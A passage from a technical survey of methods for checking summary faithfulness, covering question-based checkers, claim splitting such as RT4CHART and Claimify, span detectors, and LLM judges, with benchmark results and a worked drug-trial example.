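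QAFactEval scored 77.8% on the benchmark's test data, 3.5 percentage points above SummaC-Conv and 9.6 above QuestEval, which scored 68.2%. The "14% improvement" over earlier question-based checkers in the QAFactEval paper's abstract is the gap to QuestEval in relative terms. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv, tuned on labelled examples from each dataset, reached 79.5%. These results date from 2021.

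### What a learned comparison repairs

QAFactEval compares answers with LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of answers. LERC also uses the question and its context, and its main benefit is that it recognises paraphrases. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions by hand and found that token F1 penalised correct answers in 16% of cases, for example when one text had "Donald Trump" and the other had his full title. *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* (Fischer, Remus and Biemann, 2022) examines 50 summaries that its question-based checker scored too low. In 44% of them, token F1 failed to match correct answers, such as "optometrist" and "eye specialist".

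A more tolerant comparison can miss wrong numbers. Fischer and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations, gave a similarity of 97% whether someone was jailed for four years or seven. A later release of QuestEval averages word overlap, BERTScore and the model's confidence that the question has an answer. If BERTScore also gave 0.97 for 8.4 kg and 4.8 kg, and the model's confidence were 1, the wrong figure would score (0.5 + 0.97 + 1)/3 = 0.82.

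LERC may well score numbers more strictly, because it was trained on human judgements, but Fabbri and colleagues give no separate results for numbers. Exact match would reject 8.4 kg, but it would also reject many correct paraphrases. In tests of QAGS, it lowered the correlation on CNN and Daily Mail summaries from 0.55 to 0.46. Even a score of 0 for the wrong figure would lower the drug trial summary's average only from 0.95 to 0.91.

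No method of comparing answers can catch the error in C, because the two answers are identical. The error is in the verb, and these checkers generate questions only about nouns. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, looked at news summaries in which annotators had marked every unsupported word. Between 25% and 29% of the marked words were outside names and noun phrases. About a quarter of those were verbs, and another 10% to 17% were auxiliaries such as "has". Filtering leaves more gaps, since it removed about 30% of the phrases QAFactEval had selected.

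Answering models also tend to answer questions even when the source doesn't contain the answer. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, the question is which county signed Colin. The source says only that Worcestershire signed John, but the model answers "Worcestershire", which matches the unfaithful summary. They found this problem in 32% of the summaries that their checker had scored too high.

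### Questions that inherit the error

Kamoi and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a question written from a faulty summary can repeat the summary's error. For example, the second question in the table above is what people "who lost 8.4 kg on average" were taking. No group in the source lost 8.4 kg on average, so an accurate answering model should return "unanswerable". The checker would then mark "the drug" as wrong, although that part of the sentence is correct.

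QuestEval and QAFactEval were tested on two collections of summaries with word-level labels. In one collection's unfaithful one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 93% of QAFactEval's questions and 45% of QuestEval's copied some unsupported addition. In the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 11% of QAFactEval's questions and 9% of QuestEval's did so, and a further 34% and 17%, respectively, copied only misstatements.

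On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval passed 92.8% of correct phrases when the question was clean and 65.4% when it contained an addition. On the BBC summaries from the same collection, it passed only 65.4% even when the question was clean, and 63.8% when it contained an addition, so inherited errors cannot explain all of its mistakes.

Both checkers were poor at finding the faulty phrase. On phrases that both had evaluated, QuestEval's F1 scores for the three sets of summaries were 0.19, 0.06 and 0.45, and QAFactEval's were 0.21, 0.13 and 0.49. A trivial rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the source did better, with 0.30, 0.27 and 0.64. It would catch the 8.4 in sentence B but pass C.

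Writing better questions does not seem to solve the problem. Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand, in short, medium and long versions, and no length found errors more accurately than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Long questions inherit more errors from the summary, and short ones can be ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the source also mentions Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Choosing the best question for each phrase after the fact helped, but that requires knowing where the errors are.

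This objection concerns locating errors. It matters much less for scoring a whole summary, because questions can inherit an error only from a summary that already contains one. Wrongly failing "the drug" in B would even lower the summary's score, which is the right direction, though for a bad reason. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that developers should prefer entailment. They argue that a long question repeating nearly the whole sentence is already a weak entailment test, with an extra comparison step that can go wrong.

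### Checking the whole pair

The best alternative keeps the questions but skips the steps of answering them from the source and comparing the answers. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) splits each sentence into question-answer pairs, each covering one relation between a verb or event noun and one participant or circumstance. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". An entailment model or a language model then checks whether the source supports each pair as a whole.

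Questions that use words such as "someone" and "something" are unlikely to inherit an error from the summary. Sentence B would produce "Who lost something? Those on the drug", which the source supports, and "What did someone lose? 8.4 kg", which it does not. The error now affects only one question-answer pair.

Scoring by questions and answers can also catch a lost hedge, at least when people do the checking. In one news article, an examination could not establish whether measles was the main cause of a man's death, but the summary says he died of measles. Annotators accepted "Who died? A man" and rejected the pair giving measles as the cause. For C, however, an automatic checker would have to detect that "may reduce" does not support "reduces", and entailment models may not do this reliably.

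Cattan and colleagues collected labels for 3,098 question-answer pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs but not others, so a single label for the whole event would have hidden the difference. They also asked people which of two summaries was more faithful. Over 37 comparisons, scores based on the human pair labels correlated at 0.73 with these preferences, while an older question-based method correlated at 0.2. When GPT-4o labelled the pairs, the correlation was 0.54, which is the more relevant figure for an automatic checker. On 16 comparisons of biographies, the older method had the higher correlation, 0.81 to 0.71, but the sample was too small to show which method is better.

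When judging single question-answer pairs, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 82% on the three types of text, compared with 70% to 78% for MiniCheck. When the researchers had a small model turn the pairs into plain statements, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points. This suggests that the question form adds something to entailment, although the small model may have introduced mistakes during the conversion. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also give an example of a pair that is larger than intended, because its answer mixes several facts.

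### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about question-based checkers. In their 2025 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues call them the most effective tools for assessing factual consistency, but note that they need a lot of computation and depend on the quality of the models that generate and answer the questions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues argue that large language models should replace such multi-stage pipelines.

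The survey's assessment looks too favourable. On Goyal and Durrett's ranking test, QAGS ranked the faithful sentence higher 72.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% for DAE. Fischer and colleagues later got 71.9% with their own question-based checker and 88.5% with an entailment model.

The older checkers are still in use, partly in areas with few alternatives. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a system for query-focused summarisation in less-resourced languages, uses QAGS and QuestEval for evaluation. *PlainQAFact* (2025) adapts the approach to plain-language summaries of biomedical texts, which often deliberately add explanations. It first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the source or an added explanation, then retrieves outside knowledge to help check the sentence with questions.

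Researchers have also returned to the full procedure using large models. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to write four to ten questions about a summary, rank them by importance and answer them from the source. They request "how" and "why" questions as well as the usual ones about names, dates and places. A pair of answers counts as inconsistent if its similarity does not exceed a threshold, and the output lists each inconsistent pair with its question. For B, an evaluator could see "8.4 kg" next to "4.8 kg", which is far more useful than an average. On seven datasets with documents of 400 to 27,000 words, the highest agreement with human ratings of consistency was a Kendall's tau of 0.683 (1 would mean an identical ranking).

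That list still depends on how the answers are compared. Nguyen and colleagues offer exact or partial match, ROUGE-1, and cosine similarity between learned representations. A ROUGE-1 implementation that splits numbers at the decimal point would score the two weights as a perfect match, and the list would omit the error.

Sentence C poses a different problem because the summary leaves out the restriction, so questions written from the summary can't ask about it. A question written from the source, such as "In which patients may the drug reduce hospital admissions?", would reveal the omission, since the summary doesn't contain the answer. But *LongSumEval* would record this as missing coverage, in the same list as the omitted 14 clinics, and the consistency score would not change.

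## Splitting a text into claims

Evaluators can break a summary into questions, but they now more commonly have a language model rewrite it as claims, which are short, self-contained statements that a checker can test one at a time. The results show which claims the source supports and which it doesn't, though the rewriting can introduce new faults.

### Atomic facts

The approach became popular with *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long texts such as biographies. A single sentence can contain both true and false information, and people who label whole sentences then have to label it "partly supported", which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, calls a subjective label. FActScore uses a language model to split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a reference such as Wikipedia.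 The score is the share of atomic facts that the reference supports.

For a summary, the source takes Wikipedia's place. The drug trial summary might split like this:

| Sentence | Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The trial enrolled 412 adults. | Yes |
| A | The adults in the trial had type 2 diabetes. | Yes |
| B | Those on the drug lost weight. | Yes |
| B | Those on the drug lost 8.4 kg on average. | No |
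| C | The drug reduces hospital admissions. | No |
| D | Nausea affected 31% of treated patients. | Yes |
| E | The manufacturer funded the study. | Yes |

The score is 5/7, or 0.71, compared with 0.6 when each sentence counts once. It is higher because A now counts twice and B gets credit for the part that is right. If the splitter also divided D into "Some treated patients had nausea" and "The share with nausea was 31%", the score would be 0.75. Real splitters differ by more than this. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same splitter.

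FActScore also gives every atomic fact equal weight, so a claim about the trial's funding counts as much as one about the weight loss. It measures only the share of claims that are correct, so a text can score higher with fewer claims. The list of claims is more useful than the score because it shows the wrong figure on its own line.

### How RT4CHART works

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has found. Those documents are the source. The pipeline also handles summaries, and by default it uses GPT-4o mini for every step that needs a model.

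1. The model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. It does not see the source at this stage, so the source cannot influence the wording. Its instructions are to keep negations, quantities, time expressions and modal words such as "may".
2. A program divides the source into overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, each sharing 10 with the next. The model compares every claim with every chunk and chooses one of three labels: entailed, contradicted or not in context.
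3. A fixed rule merges the labels for each claim. One contradicting chunk makes the claim contradicted. Without one, a single supporting chunk makes it entailed. If there is neither, the label is "not in context".
4. The model compares each claim with the full source. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk, but the model must find the evidence again in the full text. If no chunk did either, it searches from the beginning.
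5. The strict rule gives the final verdict: one contradicted or unsupported claim makes the whole answer unfaithful.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about a subscription service's free trial. The source has four sentences: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; (2) only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity; (3) the free trial lasts 14 days; (4) eligible users may request one extension of seven days. In the example, each chunk has two sentences and shares one with the next.

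| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Merged label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not in context | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not in context | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Not in context | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
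| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the free trial | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context |

Checking the claim about the extension requires sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no chunk contains all three. A checker that kept only the best-matching chunk would wrongly flag the claim as unsupported. Comparing it with the full source corrects the label. The claim about email support stays unsupported because the source never mentions email support.

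### What RT4CHART achieved

On 408 answers and summaries, RT4CHART detected unfaithful texts with an F1 of 0.776 (precision 0.845, recall 0.718). The best of the four existing detectors compared, a commercial scorer from Vectara, had an F1 of 0.424. At its recommended cut-off, Vectara's scorer flagged no faithful texts but caught only 27% of the unfaithful ones, so a stricter cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

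Splitting accounts for only a small part of that lead. When Yu and colleagues put the whole source and answer into a single GPT-4o mini prompt, the F1 was 0.727. Using a general language model does not by itself explain the rest, since two of the older detectors also use one and scored lower than Vectara's. The full pipeline helped much more with finding the faulty words, with an F1 of 0.404 compared with 0.081 for the single prompt.

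Even so, RT4CHART locates errors imprecisely. On a larger set of 2,675 items, whose labels the researchers had revised, its F1 was 0.845 for judging whole texts but 0.475 for finding the faulty words. It marked 58.6% of the faulty text, but only 39.9% of what it marked was faulty, probably because it often marks a whole sentence. For sentence B, an evaluator might see all nine words highlighted instead of "8.4".

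The method is also worse at checking summaries than its overall score on the larger set suggests. F1 was 0.927 on texts generated from structured data but 0.740 on summaries, where precision was 0.668. About a third of the summaries it flagged were labeled faithful.

Comparison with the full source raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 on the 408 items and hardly changed precision. On the larger set, recall rose from 0.881 to 0.920 but precision fell from 0.811 to 0.781, which left F1 the same. With chunks of 15 sentences and an overlap of five, precision was 0.679, compared with 0.772 for the default, presumably because small chunks separate pieces of evidence that belong together.

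RT4CHART would probably catch the 8.4 kg in B, since S2 directly contradicts it. It is less certain to catch C, because Yu and colleagues report that their system can miss shifts in certainty, treating hedged evidence and an unhedged restatement as equivalent when they cover the same topic.

### How splitting loses a qualifier

A splitter can also change a sentence's meaning by dropping qualifiers. Suppose a summary faithfully says, "Among patients under 65 the drug may reduce hospital admissions." If the splitter turns this into "The drug reduces hospital admissions", the checker will correctly reject the claim, but the evaluator will see a false alarm about the original sentence.

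The reverse can happen when the summary contains an unsupported condition. Suppose D had read "Nausea affected 31% of treated patients in the first month." S4 doesn't mention the first month. If the splitter drops "in the first month", the remaining claim matches S4 and the checker can't detect the error.

Measuring these faults requires two tests, and Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran both in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. An entailment test checks whether the original sentence, with its context, implies each claim. It catches claims that have become too strong, such as the one without "may". A coverage test checks whether the claims include everything verifiable in the sentence, so it catches the omission of "in the first month". Metropolitansky and Larson compared their splitter, Claimify, with three others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All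 four used the same GPT-4o model, which also judged the results.

| Splitter | Claims that the sentence implies (%) | Verifiable details that the claims cover (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 |

VeriScore rarely distorted a claim but lost 44% of the verifiable details, partly because it often extracted nothing from a sentence that contained a factual claim. DnD kept the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the original text. Even Claimify lost one detail in eight. An evaluator who knows only that 99% of the claims are accurate could easily overlook this loss, and no checker can find an error in a detail that was not extracted. Claimify also discards any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve, including the parts that are clear. That may be sensible for fact-checking, but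 when the aim is to check a whole summary, it leaves parts unchecked.

Neither test gives separate results for hedges or numbers. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example of a lost number, in which a sentence about the 50 stars and 13 stripes of the American flag becomes a claim about "numerous stars and stripes". Related evidence on hedges comes from *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), which tested two products that extract facts from conversations for an AI agent's memory. Both products turned a hedged remark into an unhedged statement in all ten constructed cases.

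### Restoring the context

Claims also need enough context to make sense alone, and adding it is called decontextualisation. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example in which the second half of a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a repair step replaces "He" with his name. Missing conditions are harder to notice than missing names. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest supports government regulations. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete without that context, but a search might find him opposing regulation of health care.

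They therefore measured whether the missing context changed the verdict. A model wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. The researchers searched the web for evidence on each version separately and compared the verdicts, which differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some of these differences must come from the searches returning different pages, which can't happen when a checker uses one fixed source. The figure suggests that missing context can matter, but it shouldn't be read as an error rate for summary checking.

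In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep a claim's conditions attached to it. Their example gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an older system, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as one claim and puts the date and the exclusion in separate claims. TriQua stores the population as a base fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives the fact and its qualifiers together and identifies which part is wrong.

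On biographies, the original text implied about 99% of the claims from each system tested. On longer answers about more abstract subjects, two language models judged that the text implied 91% to 93% of the claims from RefChecker, 96% to 97% from VeriScore and 98% to 99% from TriQua. The damage from splitting depends on the text, so results from biographies are a poor guide to a summary full of conditions. TriQua's types of qualifier include time, place, cause and constraints, and "under 65" clearly fits one of them. Certainty is not a listed type, so "may" would have to stay in the wording of the base fact.

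Instructing the splitter to keep qualifiers, as *RT4CHART* does, takes little effort and is worth copying, but the splitter may still drop some. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) checks whether each claim still has the time, attribution, conditions and scope it needs. For a simpler check, an evaluator can list the numbers, hedges and conditions in each summary sentence and look for them in its claims. If any are missing, the checker should also receive the original sentence.

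Splitters make other mistakes. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 sets of claims that small models had extracted from biomedical answers. The models had split one fact into redundant claims in twelve sets and merged several facts into one claim in eight, and about 6% of the sets contained a claim that was not in the answer. Redundant claims mainly distort an average, but an invented claim can cause a faithful summary to fail under the strict rule.

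### Whether splitting improves the verdict

It is unclear whether splitting is worth these risks, because the evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate is mixed. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that some studies found improvements and others found declines. *TriQua* directly compares whole and split claims, using short claims that came with their evidence. With the largest Qwen3.5 model as checker, F1 was 86.2 when the model judged each claim whole, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker, which split claims. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, F1 was 87.6 for whole claims and 83.5 for TriQua. TriQua scored lower mainly because one rejected part failed the whole claim, so it rejected more supported claims.

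Splitting is least suited to short claims, but many summary sentences, including B and C, are just as short. Numbers may also be a problem. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and the model's reasoning drifted from the figure.

Splitting seems to help more when each part has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 on one dataset by 0.06 when the model received evidence matched to each part, but hardly changed it when every part came with the same general evidence. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. This favours pipelines that search the source separately for every claim, as RT4CHART does.

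A well-formed claim with the right evidence can still get the wrong verdict. In an example from Sung and colleagues, a speaker remembers her mother getting into trouble if someone was sick. Their entailment model accepted the claim that the mother got in trouble for getting sick, which turns a hypothetical into an event and changes who was sick.

### Marking the faulty words directly

Some detectors do not split the text into claims. LettuceDetect is a small model that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported, and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a marked span. It was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers, summaries and data-to-text outputs in which people marked the unsupported words. Because the detector checks the original wording, no qualifier can be lost in rewriting. In B, it should ideally mark only "8.4". In C, the missing "may" leaves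 no word to mark, so the detector would have to mark "reduces" instead.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, LettuceDetect was precise but missed a lot of faulty text. On their larger set, 72.7% of the text it marked was faulty, but it found only 29.4% of the faulty text, for an F1 of 41.9%.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested such detectors on a wider range of material. It combines 6,461 texts from six datasets with human-marked spans, and more than half of the texts are summaries. One of the datasets, FaithBench, consists of summaries by ten language models. The table gives F1 for the marked words.

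| Detector | Average over six tasks | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.498 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 |

LettuceDetect and the Llama model did very well on data like their training data and poorly on FaithBench. The Llama model marked about as much text as was typical in its training data, whatever the new data contained. PsiloQA, another small model, had the opposite bias. Its training examples contained errors 96% of the time, and it marked far too much in mostly faithful texts. GPT-5-mini was more consistent and did best on FaithBench, though its F1 of 0.387 is still low. Asking it to reason first raised its average from 0.425 to 0.498.

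LettuceDetect's 0.833 on *SHAM-Bench* is not comparable with its 41.9% in Yu and colleagues' test. The tasks and labels differ, and so do the scoring methods. *SHAM-Bench* averages F1 over texts and appears to give a faithful text a perfect score if the detector marks nothing in it. Yu and colleagues pool the marked characters from all texts, so a faithful text affects the score only if the detector wrongly marks part of it. When most texts are faithful, a detector that marks very little will look better under *SHAM-Bench*'s method.

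GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 it missed entirely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. It classified another 14% as overgeneralisations, the category closest to losing "under 65", and 11% as unsupported details. If those classifications are right, overgeneralisations made up about two-fifths of the real misses. However, no person checked the classifications, and nearly a third of the benchmark consists of the old BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected.

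### Keeping the sentence available

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), designed for checking long answers against web searches, combines whole-sentence checking with smaller units. A model identifies pairs of entities that a sentence links in a verifiable way, and these pairs, called elements, form a graph. The graph for C would have a single link, between "the drug" and "hospital admissions".

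If the graph connects all the entities and no two are more than three links apart, the model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each pair, with the full sentence in the prompt so that it can take account of negations, quantities, hedges and attributions. If some pairs remain unresolved, it rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again. B and C are simple enough for the whole-sentence check, so ElementCheck would do little for them except prevent a bad split.

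On 2,468 sentences that three systems all covered, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8% at classifying sentences as supported, refuted or unresolved. Both scored about 74% when the only labels were supported and not supported. Using the graph to choose which sentences got the detailed check helped little. It gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% when the same share of sentences was chosen by length, by number of entities or at random.

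The second search had a much larger effect. In a version without the graph rule, it raised recall on unsupported sentences from 16% to 52%, but it also raised the share of supported sentences that the system wrongly rejected from 5% to 11%. Doubling the number of search results without a second search did not help. For summaries, the equivalent would be to search the source again for anything still unresolved, as RT4CHART does with its full-source comparison.

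### Cost and failure modes

Splitting multiplies the number of checks. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split 4,903 summary sentences from TofuEval into 23,121 claims, or 4.7 per sentence, so a five-sentence summary would have about 24 claims. RT4CHART's default settings divide a 100-sentence source into six chunks, so each claim needs six local comparisons and one with the full source. If every comparison is a separate call, the summary needs 168 calls, plus five for splitting. With a small model, Yu and colleagues paid $27.93 for their 2,675 items, about one cent each, but a more expensive model would multiply that cost.

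*ElementCheck* reports how many GPT-4o-mini calls several methods needed to check long answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE needed 125 calls per answer, VeriScore 45 and ElementCheck 26. FastFact, which relies more on the model's internal knowledge, needed 23 but was less accurate. *MiniCheck* found that splitting raised costs by a factor of two to four and advised against it unless it clearly improved accuracy.

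| Approach | Work for a five-sentence summary | How it can miss an error | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | Five checks | The supported parts outweigh the wrong detail | The evidence is spread across the source |
| Claims, as in RT4CHART | About 170 calls for a 100-sentence source | The splitter drops the faulty detail | The splitter drops a hedge or invents a claim |
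| Marked words, as in LettuceDetect | One pass of a small model, if the source fits | The text differs from the training data, or the fault is a missing word | The training data had many more errors than the text |
| Elements, as in ElementCheck | About 1.5 calls per checked sentence, plus searches | A simple sentence gets only one check | One wrongly refuted pair fails the sentence |

An evaluator who needs only a verdict on each sentence can reasonably start with a capable model and the unsplit text. Splitting is more useful when someone has to correct the summary, because it pairs each rejected claim with the evidence. The original sentence should then stay next to its claims, so that a reader can tell whether the summariser or the splitter dropped a qualifier such as "may".

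## Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess another text. It needs no training on labelled summaries, and it can describe an error in words. The evaluator has to choose what the judge reads, how much of the summary it judges at once, whether it reasons before answering, and what it returns. These choices can matter more than the choice of model.

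### A single score or a label for each sentence

The simplest judge rates a whole summary from 1 to 5. G-Eval, a widely used method from 2023, takes the model's probability for each of the five ratings and computes the expected rating:

score = Σₛ s × P(s), for s from 1 to 5

Suppose the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 for the drug trial summary were 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The expected rating would be 3.63, which rounds to 4. That rating does not single out the weight loss or the hospital admissions.

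*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) asks the judge for a label and a short reason for each sentence. The nine possible labels are the seven FRANK error types, "other error" and "no error". The faithfulness score is the share of sentences labelled "no error", so a perfect judge would give the drug trial summary 0.6. On the FRANK summaries, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 86.4% at deciding whether a sentence contained an error, but averaged only 42.2% accuracy at naming the error type. The written reason is therefore likely to be more useful than the label.

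The sentence labels did not produce a better overall score. FineSurE's scores had a correlation of 0.833 with human judgements, and G-Eval's, which also came from GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.841. But FineSurE also lists the sentences that failed. In *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026) use only the scores. They train a cheaper model to predict them and treat them as the ground truth, so their model may also learn FineSurE's mistakes.

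### Describing errors in words

Peisakhovsky and colleagues had judges list every error in free text. They argue that judges cannot describe some errors clearly in the usual formats. In the source text of their example, the police investigate Philips for a month after it sells over 250,000 units on Amazon, then let it carry on. In the summary, Amazon is investigated after record sales and has to stop operating. The drug trial summary has similar problems.

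| Format | Problem in the Philips example | Problem in sentence C |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | The false claim of a "record" involves no wrong entity | The fault is in "reduces", which is not an entity |
| Marked spans | Annotators could mark "record", "record number" or the whole phrase | The missing "may" leaves no word to mark |
| Atomic facts | "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is wrong, but the label does not show whether the fault is the company, the authority or the order | The whole claim fails, with no sign of which qualifier is missing |
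| Question-answer pairs | One answer mixes the company, the timing and the record | "What reduces hospital admissions? The drug" fails without showing why |

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection benchmarks, found that where annotators draw the boundaries of a span can substantially change a detector's reported results. A free-text description avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error.

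### The FINAL benchmark

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their benchmark, FINAL, from an older dataset called DeFacto, in which annotators had explained why summaries were unfaithful. They took 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent and 500 labelled consistent, and rewrote the explanations as separate descriptions, each covering one error. Only a quarter of the explanations were usable without changes. The researchers then had a language model suggest further errors and checked each suggestion themselves.

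This second pass raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. It also found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent. A judge that caught those errors would have lost points under the old labels. The researchers then removed summaries that were almost entirely fabricated and cases they could not settle, which left 1,405 examples, 1,121 of them with errors. Two annotators agreed on 88% of the 150 examples they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.73.

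The team tested four models from 2024, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. They used GPT-4o to match each model's list of errors with the human list. Compared with human matching, GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

| Method | Claude recall | Claude precision | Claude F1 | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the errors directly | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
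| List the errors after seeing examples | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Reason first, then list the errors | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Split into atomic facts, then check each | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Ask whether anything is wrong, then list the errors | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The best F1 of 0.67 is now out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Asking the models first whether a summary had any errors lowered average recall from 0.57 to 0.42, because they passed many faulty summaries at that step. Even for a yes-or-no verdict, it worked better to ask for a list of errors and fail any summary with at least one. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes the model examine the text more thoroughly. Telling the model that a summary contained errors helped less. With GPT-4o, it raised recall from 0.51 to 0.55 but lowered precision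 from 0.77 to 0.70.

All four models missed the true but unsupported additions described earlier more often than any other type of error. To find out why, the researchers had annotators replace the true details with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London, and tested only GPT-4o on these versions. It caught 88.1% of them, so it could evidently spot an unsupported addition when the detail was wrong. If the drug trial summary had added a brand name for the drug, GPT-4o would probably be more likely to accept the correct name than a wrong one.

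Many of the false alarms were complaints about omissions. Others were complaints about statements that the source implied. An evaluator could reduce complaints about omissions by requiring the judge to quote the faulty words in the summary each time. The judge would have nothing to quote for the missing placebo result, but for C it could quote "reduces hospital admissions".

### Reasoning and whole-summary verdicts

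Letting the judge reason also helped in newer tests. Huang and Lane found the largest gain with Qwen3-4B, a small model whose average F1 for marking faulty words rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Without reasoning, it often marked words in faithful texts, and reasoning raised its score on those texts from 0.13 to 0.67. OLMo-3-7B instead marked too few words, and reasoning raised its score on faulty texts from 0.28 to 0.39.

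In 2026, a strong model still had difficulty judging a whole summary with a single verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on 400 summaries, half of them originals and half deliberately unfaithful versions. GPT-5.4 was right 69.3% of the time and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini 69.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, because the test counted every original summary as faithful. The study did not compare these verdicts with sentence-level ones, so it does not show how much judging each sentence separately would have helped.

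### What the judge reads

The judge must see the source, but many general-purpose judge prompts include only the user's request and the answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of up to 17. On LLM-AggreFact, their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

Adding a good reference summary to the prompt can lower a judge's precision. Kumar and colleagues found that including one alongside a news article removed 82% of the precision gain from including the article. Many different summaries of an article can be acceptable, so a judge may wrongly mark a difference from the reference as an error. Evaluators who have reference summaries should therefore leave them out of a faithfulness prompt.

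Two additions to the prompt reduced false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint lowered the average from 3.36 to 2.88 false complaints per error-free text. In a separate test, stating the requirements the text had to meet lowered the average by 3.59. Giving the judges only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. For a short source like the drug trial, though, selecting passages saves little and could leave out a condition stated elsewhere.

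The prompt must also specify the right property. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, label 900 responses to general-knowledge questions. They used one prompt about whether the reference answer supported the response and another about whether the response was factually correct. People had labelled the responses for factual correctness, and most judges agreed with them more under the second prompt, because the first penalised true claims that were missing from the reference answer. Someone evaluating summaries usually wants such additions flagged, so the prompt should be about support from the source and avoid words such as "accurate" or "correct".

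### Results by type of error

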